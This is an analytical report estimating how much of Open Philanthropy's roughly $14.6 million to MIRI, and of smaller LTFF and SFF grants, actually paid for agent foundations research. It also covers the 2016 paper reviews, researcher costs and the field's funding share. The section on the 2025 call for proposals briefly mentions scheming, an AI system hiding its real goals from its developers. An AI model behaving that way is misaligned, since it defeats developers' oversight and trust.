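Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.6 million in four general-support grants between 2016 and 2020. Judging by the share of MIRI's researchers who worked on agent foundations, only about $3.2 million to $6.1 million of this paid for that research. Open Philanthropy was sceptical of agent foundations from the start, and awarded more than half of the money in 2020, when most of MIRI's researchers were working on something else.

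| Awarded | Sum | Term | Basis for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | one year | a review of five research results |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years | a very positive new review of logical induction, among other reasons |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | two years | a committee's combined judgment |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years | a committee's combined judgment |
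| **Total** | **$14,606,250** | | |

The 2019 figure includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November. MIRI (2020) put the second half of the 2019 grant at about $1.06 million, so the original award was probably about $2.1 million and the addition about $0.5 million. The total leaves out a separate $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplies most of the money for the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists only $6,243,750 for the 2020 grant. The other $1.46 million was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to let Open Philanthropy allocate some of his donations. Open Philanthropy dropped the plan after Delo faced legal charges. In an update to *Co-funding Partnership with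 Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) wrote that Delo never paid anything and that Moskovitz and Tuna covered the whole amount. The larger figure is therefore correct, and Good Ventures' record apparently shows the originally planned split.

### What the 2016 review found

In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. To help it decide, it asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It preferred work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have worked on. The review covered five results:

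- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about how a program that checks proofs can trust another program that does the same.
- *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is about making predictions when the outcomes take longer and longer to arrive, as the results of long computations do.
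- *Optimal Predictors* was Vanessa Kosoy's unfinished draft on logical uncertainty.
- Logical induction was then an unpublished result, which MIRI presented in person.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the written papers. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. These reviewers didn't see the work on logical induction because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential, so Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

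The outside reviewers judged whether each paper's arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited time for deduction. The advisers considered whether the work would make AI safer, which the reviewers did not have to judge, and how far each result advanced MIRI's own agenda.

The proof-checking paper did best. It offers a partial way around the Löbian obstacle by having each system verify a successor with slightly weaker assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool that can do this for any chosen number of steps, if one assumes that enough extremely large sets exist.

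In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that the two had not yet tried their method on a program that updates itself. One adviser found the work about as promising as other AI safety research. Another thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but "less promising than usual" for safety, because future AI systems would probably rely on rules of thumb and use formal proof only when it helped.

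Neither outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was excited by it. The paper's algorithm improves its probabilities the longer it runs, but its running time grows extremely fast. One reviewer suspected that someone who had to stop the algorithm early could not tell how far the current probability was from the final one. An adviser saw a related problem for safety, because an algorithm could assign probability 1 to a statement it had not proved and still meet the paper's standard, as long as it eventually corrected that probability.

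*Asymptotic Convergence* received the harshest comments. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof that looked repairable, and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. Another thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. One reviewer found it almost self-defeating that the method allows unlimited computing power, since the problem arises from not having enough.

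Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers overall found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for the proof-checking paper. Opinions of Kosoy's draft were very mixed. The advisers likened the five results, taken together, to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. MIRI's staff did about four researcher-years of work in 2015 alone, but the five results were only a selection of their output, so the comparison doesn't measure MIRI's productivity.

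Most of the advisers did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI, although some thought it could help. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the research's relevance "particularly tentative".

### Why Open Philanthropy still made a grant

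Open Philanthropy decided against the $1.5 million a year but thought $500,000 was better than nothing, partly because its assessment might be wrong. Few people were qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could be very valuable, because MIRI was less likely than other groups to get money from traditional sources.

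Several of the other reasons had little to do with agent foundations. Open Philanthropy wanted more people working on AI safety, with a wider range of views, and it thought MIRI's new machine learning agenda might turn out better than the old one. It credited MIRI with explaining, early and in detail, the problem of aligning an AI system's values. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they spent on the review.

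Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI sometimes communicated in ways that made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of safety, and it worried that MIRI had little practical experience of machine learning. It chose $500,000 partly for what the figure would signal to others. The sum was similar to what it expected to give strong academic researchers, but Open Philanthropy said this did not mean it valued MIRI's research as highly as theirs.

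When MIRI (2016) announced this grant, it said the money would support both the agent foundations and the machine learning agendas. So even this grant, the smallest of the four and the closest in time to MIRI's early theoretical work, did not pay for agent foundations alone.

### MIRI's reply

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, agreed with many of the criticisms. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was very compelling alone. He said they mattered as a pair, which reviewers who judged them separately would have missed. One offered a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the other a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi. The simplest methods for each turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages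 led to logical induction.

He also defended the slow algorithms. MIRI was looking for a general theory of how to reason about mathematical facts, and the existing ideals of inductive reasoning could not be computed. He counted a computable algorithm as progress, even if it took an absurdly long time to run.

In one of his more technical replies, Soares discussed a standard forecasting method that a reviewer had suggested instead of MIRI's. The method gives more weight to forecasters who have been right more often. Soares said it failed on an example already in the paper, in which the result of a single coin toss counts many times over. If the coin lands heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads appears to have a long record of success, so the method gives that forecaster more weight even though the next toss is just as likely to be tails. Another outside reviewer was not convinced by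 the paper's use of this example, so the reply probably did not settle the matter. Soares conceded that the proof, which had gaps, was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

MIRI had expected unenthusiastic reviews. Before they came in, Soares put the chance of a "good" verdict from outside reviewers at 20 per cent for *Inductive Coherence* and 8 per cent for *Asymptotic Convergence*. Those two predictions held up well, but he had given the proof-checking paper only a 10 per cent chance. He thought a different result, on how agents can learn to predict each other in games, had more than a 40 per cent chance of impressing outsiders. He included it in his list of MIRI's five best results, which counted the two logical uncertainty papers as one, but Open Philanthropy did not include it among the five it reviewed.

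The poor reviews are less surprising because they were predicted, but the predictions don't show that the work was good. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought MIRI had made an odd mistake by submitting technically unimpressive papers when technical quality was what people doubted. A MIRI employee attributed the choice of papers to an honest miscommunication about what the outside reviews were meant to test.

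Eliezer Yudkowsky objected more generally to judging safety research by its difficulty. In comments that Soares included in his reply, Yudkowsky said that the most useful ideas would probably have very simple cores, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem would think they could have thought of those ideas themselves. He expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were unsolved. This may be true, but outsiders would then have no easy way to tell an important simple idea from an unimportant one.

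Soares and the advisers disagreed about relevance for reasons broader than any of the papers. Soares agreed that advanced AI systems would rely on rules of thumb, and that researchers would probably not understand the first smarter-than-human systems in a principled way. But he was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning such systems without that understanding. He also thought basic research could more easily change what kind of AI people build first. If he was wrong on either point, the case for funding agent foundations would be much weaker, even if the theorems were good.

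### Larger grants with less explanation

Open Philanthropy had said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year. In October 2017, 14 months after the first grant, it went beyond a renewal and awarded MIRI $1.25 million a year for three years.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the main reason for the large grant as a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who had an outstanding reputation in the field and was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It was still sceptical because of most of its technical advisers' opinions, but it now had more confidence that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several more grants in AI safety, so it was less worried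 that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

The favourable review supports Soares's claim that the two unimpressive papers had led to something better. It is weaker evidence that agent foundations would help with alignment, because it was one expert's opinion and Open Philanthropy's other advisers remained unconvinced.

Logical induction, an agent foundations result, helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI more money in the same year that MIRI turned towards engineering. MIRI expected to spend some of the grant on research engineers, so the estimate of funding for agent foundations should not include the whole grant.

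Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's annual budget. Its grant of $1.25 million a year was 45 per cent of what MIRI planned to spend in 2018, but only a third of what MIRI actually spent.

In 2019 and 2020, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI by combining its members' judgments. When explaining the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before. It listed MIRI's planned activities as alignment research, a summer fellowship, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Open Philanthropy explained the 2020 grant in almost the same words and did not discuss any particular research result.

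These explanations are short, although Open Philanthropy had expected in 2016 to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two years. It had said that it would probably renew its support only if MIRI could make a clearer case for agent foundations, produce impressive machine learning results or have some other new positive effect. Neither of the later write-ups mentions such a reassessment. The committee may have considered the research carefully, but the published reasons don't show what its members thought of it. A review like the one in 2016 would also have been difficult by then, because MIRI was keeping most of its new results private.

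The last grant was worth about $3.85 million a year, more than two and a half times the annual amount Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016 because of its doubts about the research. Together with the rest of the 2019 grant, it gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021.

### How much of the money paid for agent foundations

The table below divides the grants the same way as MIRI's spending, by the share of its research staff who worked on agent foundations during each grant. The calculation spreads multi-year grants evenly across the years they covered.

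| Grant | Years used | Agent foundations share | Amount for agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | late 2016 | 50–57% | $0.25M–$0.29M |
| 2017 | 2018–2020 | 23–44% | $0.88M–$1.65M |
| 2019 | 2019–2020 | 21–41% | $0.54M–$1.09M |
| 2020 | 2020–2021 | 20–40% | $1.54M–$3.08M |
| **Total** | | **22–42%** | **$3.2M–$6.1M** |

Counting the full $14.6 million as funding for agent foundations would overstate that funding by a factor of two to five. The 2020 grant causes most of the error, because it accounts for 53 per cent of the money and came when agent foundations' share of the research staff was at its lowest. It also outlasted the engineering push it was mainly meant to support, so some of it probably paid for the search for a new strategy. The estimate is least reliable for 2021 and may be too high for 2018 and 2019, for the same reasons as the estimates of MIRI's spending.

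An average share can also mislead readers about what the grants changed. If Open Philanthropy's money mainly let MIRI grow after 2017, it paid for very few additional agent foundations researchers. Without the grants, MIRI might have kept the same small team on its other donations and hired fewer engineers.

On the other hand, the team might have been at risk if MIRI had lost a funder that expected to cover about half of its budget. General support also helped MIRI keep large reserves, which made it easier to employ people on research with no obvious end date. How much the team depended on Open Philanthropy is therefore uncertain, but the team's share of the research staff is still a reasonable way to divide MIRI's spending.

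Dividing the grants according to the donor's intentions would give a different answer. About half of MIRI's researchers were working on agent foundations when Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant, but it made the grant largely for other reasons. It increased its support in 2017 largely because of an agent foundations result, although a smaller share of the money went to that research. This section divides the grants by staff because the aim is to estimate how much paid research there was.

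### What Open Philanthropy funded after 2020

The $14.6 million covers only the four grants to MIRI, so any later or smaller grants for agent foundations or decision theory would add to it. Judging by Open Philanthropy's general priorities, funding for the subject seems to have become harder to get, at least until 2026.

By October 2024, Open Philanthropy had awarded about $28 million that year for technical AI safety, according to an outside analysis of its grants database. Sixty-eight per cent of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do and how they behave. Much of that funding came through a single call for proposals to build benchmarks for language models.

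Funding for everything else fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and the analysis projected $10.8 million for all of 2024, 83 per cent less than in 2022. The 2020 grant to MIRI would have used more than a third of that $10.8 million in each year of its term.

The figures are approximate because the analyst spent a few hours on the work and classified most grants by their names alone. A few large multi-year grants can also swing a single year's total widely. The analyst grouped theoretical research separately but did not give an amount for it in the main findings, so the fall may have been larger or smaller for agent foundations. Even so, MIRI's former researchers began looking for money in a year when the largest funder was spending much less on technical research outside evaluations.

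In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical research. *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed the 21 research areas it wanted to fund, which did not include agent foundations. Two areas were under the heading "Trust from first principles", but both were about trained models. One was estimating how likely a model is to misbehave in very rare situations, and the other was explaining theoretically why models generalise as they do. These two areas would suit several groups in the wide count, particularly the Alignment Research Center and Timaeus, better than anyone in the narrow count.

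Agent foundations researchers could have applied under two other areas, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy said it would set a high bar for both, and advised applicants who had other possible topics to choose one of those instead. Applicants with a new approach also had to explain how it would deal with scheming, in which an AI system hides its real goals from its developers. Open Philanthropy allowed proposals outside the 21 areas but gave them lower priority. It acknowledged that the list favoured subjects its evaluators already knew, and said the list was not a ranking of what mattered most.

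The call's reasoning was closer to MIRI's than its list of topics was. Open Philanthropy expected many current safety methods to fail once AI systems became much more capable than people, and wanted "a more principled theory" of how those systems behave. Soares had made a similar argument in 2016. But Open Philanthropy mostly wanted to look for that theory by studying the networks that companies were already training, while agent foundations researchers start from idealised agents. Open Philanthropy also wrote in the call that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. Its advisers had thought agent foundations least likely to help if human-level AI came soon and through deep learning.

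In 2026, the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, resumed support for an agent foundations team through its grant to Resolution. If the $108 million that Resolution is sure to receive were split by planned staff numbers, the team's share would be $7 million to $14 million. That is more than the estimate for all four MIRI grants, but it is probably too high, because Resolution also plans to spend heavily on experiments and automated research. At MIRI's 2019 cost per researcher, a team of five would need about $1.6 million a year, so even $7 million would last it more than four years.

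## Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and small donors

Agent foundations groups received at least $304,000 in small grants after MIRI closed its agent foundations team in June 2024. That would pay an experienced independent researcher for about two and a half years, or a newcomer on a typical stipend for about six. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants from 2017 until it announced its closure in 2026, probably gave the field between $0.6 million and $2.1 million in total. That estimate is rough because it extrapolates from grants worth about 5 per cent of the fund's spending.

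### How the LTFF worked

The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. It would pay for almost anything that might improve the long-term future, and over time most of its money went to reducing risks from AI.

The fund was small at first. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), it spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend $3–8 million in 2021. That year it replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)* invited requests for amounts from $1,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more.

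The managers worked part-time and had other jobs in the field. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund in 2021, worked for Open Philanthropy, though she said her views on grants were her own. Evan Hubinger, another manager, had joined MIRI's research staff in 2019. The fund chose such people because it thought they would judge projects better if they spent most of their time on research or running organisations.

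### Which grants paid for agent foundations

A grant's title, its stated purpose and the recipient's known field are usually enough to classify it. The narrow count includes only grants for research on idealised agents, such as work on decision theory, embedded agency or a formal treatment of corrigibility. The broad count also includes general support for any organisation that had an agent foundations team, and grants to people who assisted a researcher in the narrow count, even if their own work was empirical.

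The grants below come from two rounds, April 2019 and July 2021.

| Round | Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Alex Turner | $30,000 | a thesis on "Limited Agent Foundations" | strict |
| April 2019 | MIRI | $50,000 | unrestricted | generous |
| July 2021 | James Bernardi | $28,320 | eight months' salary to work with Michael Cohen | generous |

Turner studied corrigibility and mild optimisation, which means designing an agent that pursues its goal without going to extremes. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 Grant Decision* (2019) gives a total of $923,150 for that round, so his grant was 3 per cent of it. Adding MIRI's whole grant raises the share to 9 per cent, or to 4 to 6 per cent if MIRI's grant is counted only in proportion to the share of its researchers who worked on agent foundations in 2019. These are minimum figures, since other grants in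 the round may also have paid for mathematical work on agents.

The same round included $28,000, slightly less than Turner's research grant, to give the winners of two mathematics olympiads copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The classification covers 16 of the 18 grants in the July 2021 round, worth $898,869 of the $982,469 total. None of the 16 meets the strict rule. One went to Bernardi, a machine learning engineer who planned to build demonstrations of theoretical work by Cohen, who is one of the seven independent researchers in the narrow count for 2025. Eight of the 16, worth about $456,000, went to technical AI safety research, training and support. Bernardi's grant was 6 per cent of that amount and 3 per cent of the total for all 16.

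The fund spread the rest of the July money across many subjects. The two largest grants were $200,000 for a forecasting tournament on existential risk and $177,000 to set up a nonprofit for AI governance. Others paid for a master's degree in machine learning, a book on the history of longtermist thinking and data on how long laws last.

Across the two rounds, one grant qualifies on the strict reading, with 1.6 per cent of the money, and three qualify on the generous reading, with 5.9 per cent. Applying those shares to the fund's $35 million gives the estimate of $0.6 million to $2.1 million. All of that money would have been granted after 2016, because the LTFF did not exist in MIRI's early years. Two rounds are a poor guide to nine years of grantmaking, and a single large grant to MIRI in another round could push the generous total above $2.1 million.

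### Errors in the public record

Even a complete classification of the public grants would miss some money, because the fund made public reports optional for grantees in 2021. In the fund's April 2023 report, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues said that 52 grantees had asked to be left out. These grantees received $1.41 million in total, an average of about $27,000 each. One undisclosed grant of that size to a decision theorist would nearly double the strict total for the two rounds above.

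The share of anonymous grants that went to agent foundations was probably no higher than the share of public grants, and it may have been lower. Researchers used to MIRI's secrecy might have preferred an anonymous grant, but independent researchers looking for a job or another funder had a reason to make theirs public.

Public records can also overstate what the fund spent. In an update to *July 2021* (2021), by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, the fund noted that Dan Hendrycks never took the $10,000 it had awarded him for a competition. It also reduced its listed grant for the forecasting tournament from $572,000 to $200,000 because another donor had paid the other $372,000, so a total copied from the first version would be too high.

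Jaan Tallinn gave the LTFF $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2021, equal to 69 per cent of the July round, or 8 to 23 per cent of what the LTFF expected to spend that year. Some of the LTFF's grants were therefore partly Tallinn's money, and adding all of SFF's recommendations to all of the LTFF's grants would count that money twice.

### Why the fund closed

The LTFF's managers decided in 2026 to step back. Their outgoing head explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that few others had funded AI safety in 2017, but several funders now ran large programmes. The managers also thought their other projects would do more good. Oliver Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors can fund projects together.

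Another reason was legal. The outgoing head said that many of the most exciting grants, including some to individuals and for-profit companies, had taken disproportionate time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over the years, this had affected which grants the head would consider. Agent foundations depends more than most subjects on people without an employer, so a fund that found it harder to pay individuals would have been less useful to the field.

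The outgoing head also argued that full-time grantmakers seldom develop a deep understanding of any field, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that are overlooked or "low status". This is relevant to agent foundations because outsiders find its results hard to assess. But even the LTFF's working researchers gave the subject only a small part of the fund's money in the two rounds above, perhaps because they received few applications from the field.

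About $3.7 million remained. The managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of it, roughly $2.8 million, to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. They planned to give the other $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund, which replaces the LTFF at EA Funds and has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin.

EA Funds chose a new name because the LTFF's reputation reflected the judgment of particular people, who were leaving. Lundin's fund also has a narrower scope than the LTFF and focuses mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance. It accepts applications from individuals at any time, as the LTFF did, and expects most of its grants to be under $150,000. It plans to publish quarterly reports that include private grants in the totals, so later estimates should have fewer gaps.

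Lightcone agreed to waive its 5 per cent fee on the LTFF's contribution, which could save up to $140,000. It wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since Habryka helps run both organisations. One reader welcomed the waiver but thought the larger conflict was over who would get the money. In such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader considered this unavoidable, and acceptable if everyone acknowledged it.

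### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF chooses grants with a method called the S-Process, which Lightcone Commons has also adopted. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one donor is giving away $10 million and another $5 million, and both want to fund a $90,000 project, the first pays $60,000 and the second $30,000.

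This should help a subject that most evaluators don't rate highly, because a project doesn't need majority support if one donor relies heavily on an evaluator who likes it. A committee that had to agree might give the same project nothing.

The amounts for agent foundations were modest. In 2025, SFF recommended $165,000 and $79,000 for two projects of AFFINE, the network that tried to raise money for MIRI's former researchers. The total, $244,000, is less than what MIRI spent per researcher in 2019. Counting all of it as funding for agent foundations is generous, because AFFINE was also turning towards training, and the part that paid people to do research could be much less.

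Lightcone Commons may be another source of funding for agent foundations. It expects to distribute $15–25 million in its first round and to hold further rounds about every three months. Its donors include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz's money also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, so there are fewer independent sources of money than funds. Different evaluators could still reach different decisions about the same applicant, which gives applicants some protection if one funder doubts their work.

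### Small donors

Appeals to the public have raised little for agent foundations. Vanessa Kosoy's appeal for CORAL raised nothing, and one supporter pledged Abram Demski $500 a month, or $6,000 a year.

AFFINE used Manifund, a website where people can donate to individual projects, to ask for two months of minimum-wage pay for its three organisers. They would recruit mentors, study training programmes run by MIRI and John Wentworth, work out how to approach academics and write better funding pitches. Without a steady funder, a field has to spend some of the money it raises on further fundraising. The request covered half a year of full-time work in total, but it would not add to the count of researchers because all of the work would be organising.

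### What a researcher-year costs

Stated stipends give a low figure for the cost of one researcher's work for a year. The yearly amounts below assume full-time work, with hourly pay converted at 2,000 hours a year.

| Payment | Work | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $28,320 for eight months (LTFF, 2021) | Bernardi's research | $42,000 |
| £36,000 a year (Dovetail, 2025) | research fellowship | $47,000, at $1.30 to the pound |
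| $25,000 for six months (LTFF, 2021) | advising new safety researchers | $50,000 |
| $25 an hour (Dovetail, first fellowship) | research fellowship | $50,000 |
| $27,819 for six months (LTFF, 2021) | writing a book | $56,000 |
| $10,000 a month (suggested to Demski, 2024) | experienced researcher | $120,000 |
| $316,000 per researcher (MIRI, 2019) | all of MIRI's spending | $316,000 |

About $50,000 is fair pay for a newcomer. It is too low for someone like Demski, who could probably earn much more elsewhere and would have to pay for insurance and a place to work. The $10,000 a month is only one reader's idea of a full salary, but it is more realistic for an experienced researcher than any of the stipends. MIRI's cost includes much more than salaries, so it is closer to what it takes to run an institute.

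At these prices, the known small grants after June 2024 would have paid for the following amounts of research:

| Grants | Sum | At $50,000 | At $120,000 | At $316,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFFINE, two SFF grants | $244,000 | 4.9 years | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| Dovetail's first grant | $60,000 | 1.2 years | 0.5 years | 0.2 years |
| **Total** | **$304,000** | **6.1 years** | **2.5 years** | **1.0 year** |

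These grants most plausibly paid for between 2.5 and 6.1 researcher-years in total, because Dovetail mostly paid newcomers and AFFINE was set up for experienced people. A narrow count of about 14 people implies roughly 32 researcher-years of work between July 2024 and September 2026, so the grants covered between 8 and 19 per cent of it. The share is lower if AFFINE spent much of its money on organising.

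Dovetail's later fellowships would raise the total a little, by at most 1.2 researcher-years. Six fellows for ten weeks at £36,000 a year would cost about £21,000 if they worked half-time, or £42,000 if they worked full-time. The rest of the work must have been unpaid or funded in other ways, such as by larger grants, ordinary jobs and savings.

The LTFF's last $2.8 million would make only a small difference if agent foundations got its usual share of 1.6 to 5.9 per cent. That would be $46,000 to $166,000, enough to pay an experienced researcher for five to 18 months.

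The Transformative AI Fund is better suited to individuals than to teams. A grant of $150,000 could pay one experienced researcher for 15 months, but a team of three would need $360,000 a year, and the fund expects grants above $300,000 to be rare. MIRI's former researchers could each have applied separately, but that would not have given them an institution or anyone to run it.

### Short grants for long research

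Most of the LTFF's July 2021 salary grants with a stated length ran for six to eight months. Grants this short can let newcomers find out whether they are good at the research without giving up several years, and the funder loses little if they aren't. The LTFF was also willing to pay people before they had much of a track record.

Research on agent foundations often takes longer than a six-month grant lasts. According to Nate Soares, the two papers on logical uncertainty that disappointed Open Philanthropy's reviewers were steps towards logical induction. If MIRI's researchers had relied on six-month grants, those papers might have been all they could show when they applied for a renewal, and a sensible funder could have stopped paying them just before their best result.

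The LTFF did try to allow for this. It had funded Joe Collman in November 2019 and September 2020, and it gave him another $35,000 in July 2021. Collman worked outside agent foundations, on debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems by having them argue against each other. He had found a new problem with debate, and his latest idea looked promising. But Adam Gleave, the manager who explained the grant, had no detailed write-up to assess, a difficulty that theoretical work often presents. After several years of funding, Gleave would usually want to see a record of successful projects.

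Gleave gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because ambitious research may not produce results quickly. He also said he would put more weight on concrete output if Collman applied again. This was reasonable for the fund, which had no other good way to tell slow progress from no progress, but it gives researchers a reason to choose problems that will produce a paper before their next application.

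Short grants also make it harder to keep a collaboration together. Before paying Bernardi, the LTFF paid David Reber to work with Cohen on the same project. When Reber stopped, Cohen needed a new collaborator and the fund had to assess another application. Newcomers to the field may need six weeks just to understand the problems, so each replacement uses up a substantial part of a six-month grant.

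Applications also take time. The LTFF's median response time in its April 2023 report was 29 days, which is fast for a funder. Even so, a researcher on a six-month grant would have had to apply by the end of the fifth month to avoid a break in pay, and even that would have been too late for the half of applicants who waited longer than the median. If each application took two weeks to prepare, a researcher on six-month grants would spend about 8 per cent of their time applying, compared with just over 1 per cent on three-year grants.

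Short grants can support long research if the same people keep renewing them and learn to trust the researcher's judgment. The LTFF's closure interrupts those relationships. Its outgoing head will advise the Transformative AI Fund, and some of the other managers will continue to make grants through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. A theorist who had earned the trust of one of them may still find a sympathetic grantmaker, but will have to persuade Lundin's team from the beginning.

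## The share of alignment funding that went to agent foundations

In 2016, agent foundations received between a third and a half of the money spent on technical alignment research outside AI companies. Its share was roughly 5 to 17 per cent in 2020 and at most about 1.6 per cent in 2025. The share fell mostly because spending on other research grew. Spending on agent foundations rose between 2016 and 2020, then probably fell by about half.

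### How to calculate the share

The calculation for any year is:

share = (f × M + G) ÷ T

Here f is the fraction of MIRI's research staff who worked on agent foundations, M is what MIRI spent, G is what others working on agent foundations spent from grants, and T is all spending on technical alignment.

G must exclude grants to MIRI because MIRI's spending already includes the money its donors gave it. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million, and MIRI happened to spend $7.7 million that year. Adding the two would give $15.4 million for work that cost $7.7 million. G must also exclude the Long-Term Future Fund's $50,000 grant to MIRI in 2019.

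A multi-year grant also has to be spread over its term. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records that Open Philanthropy awarded a three-year grant of $28.7 million in September 2025 to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research. Only about $3.2 million of that belongs to 2025, so counting the whole grant in 2025 would overstate that year's funding from it ninefold.

Large donations cause the same problem when an organisation saves them. Two cryptocurrency donors gave MIRI $19.6 million in 2021, more than twice what it spent in any year. Counting donations by the date they were received would make it look as if agent foundations boomed in 2021, although the team did not grow.

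### What the whole field spent

Nobody has published a consistent series for T. The available estimates cover different funders and different kinds of work:

| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.6M | all AI safety work, including AI companies |
| 2019 | $40M | all work on AI risk paid for by donors in effective altruism |
| 2023 | $46M | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants |
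| about 2023 | $32M (range $19M–$54M) | safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture |
| 2024 | $168M | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2024 | $450M–$750M, implied | all philanthropy for AI safety and security |
| 2025 | $351M | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | about $550M | seven large funders, including governance work |

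The 2016 estimate is the most useful, because the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) separated technical research from strategy and outreach and tried to count money when people spent it. The $40 million for 2019 comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which averages Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019 and adds a guess for smaller donors. Its author called the figures "extremely rough".

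The two figures for 2024 are far apart. The smaller, $168 million, is Coefficient Giving's own funding, as reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The larger is derived from its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion and estimated that this was about 20 times what AI safety and security received. The larger figure probably includes policy work, which would explain some of the gap.

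Public grant databases give even lower figures. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found only $28 million of technical grants for roughly the first ten months of 2024, even though it counted fieldbuilding. Open Philanthropy often publishes grants late and never publishes some of them. A reader of Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Totals built from such databases therefore tend to be too low, which makes agent foundations' share look too large.

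Some funders also give money to other funders. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2022 income and $5 million of a $20 million programme at the US National Science Foundation. Adding up every funder's grants would count this money twice.

### 2016

Agent foundations took up 83 per cent of MIRI's research time in 2016 if the equal split with machine learning began in September, or 71 per cent if it began in June. Applying these shares to MIRI's spending of $1.73 million gives $1.23 million to $1.44 million for agent foundations.

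Very little funding went to agent foundations outside MIRI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had awarded a round of AI safety grants in 2015, funded a project at Cambridge on applying formal verification to reflective reasoning, which is close to MIRI's work on self-trust. About $10,000 of that grant counts toward 2016.

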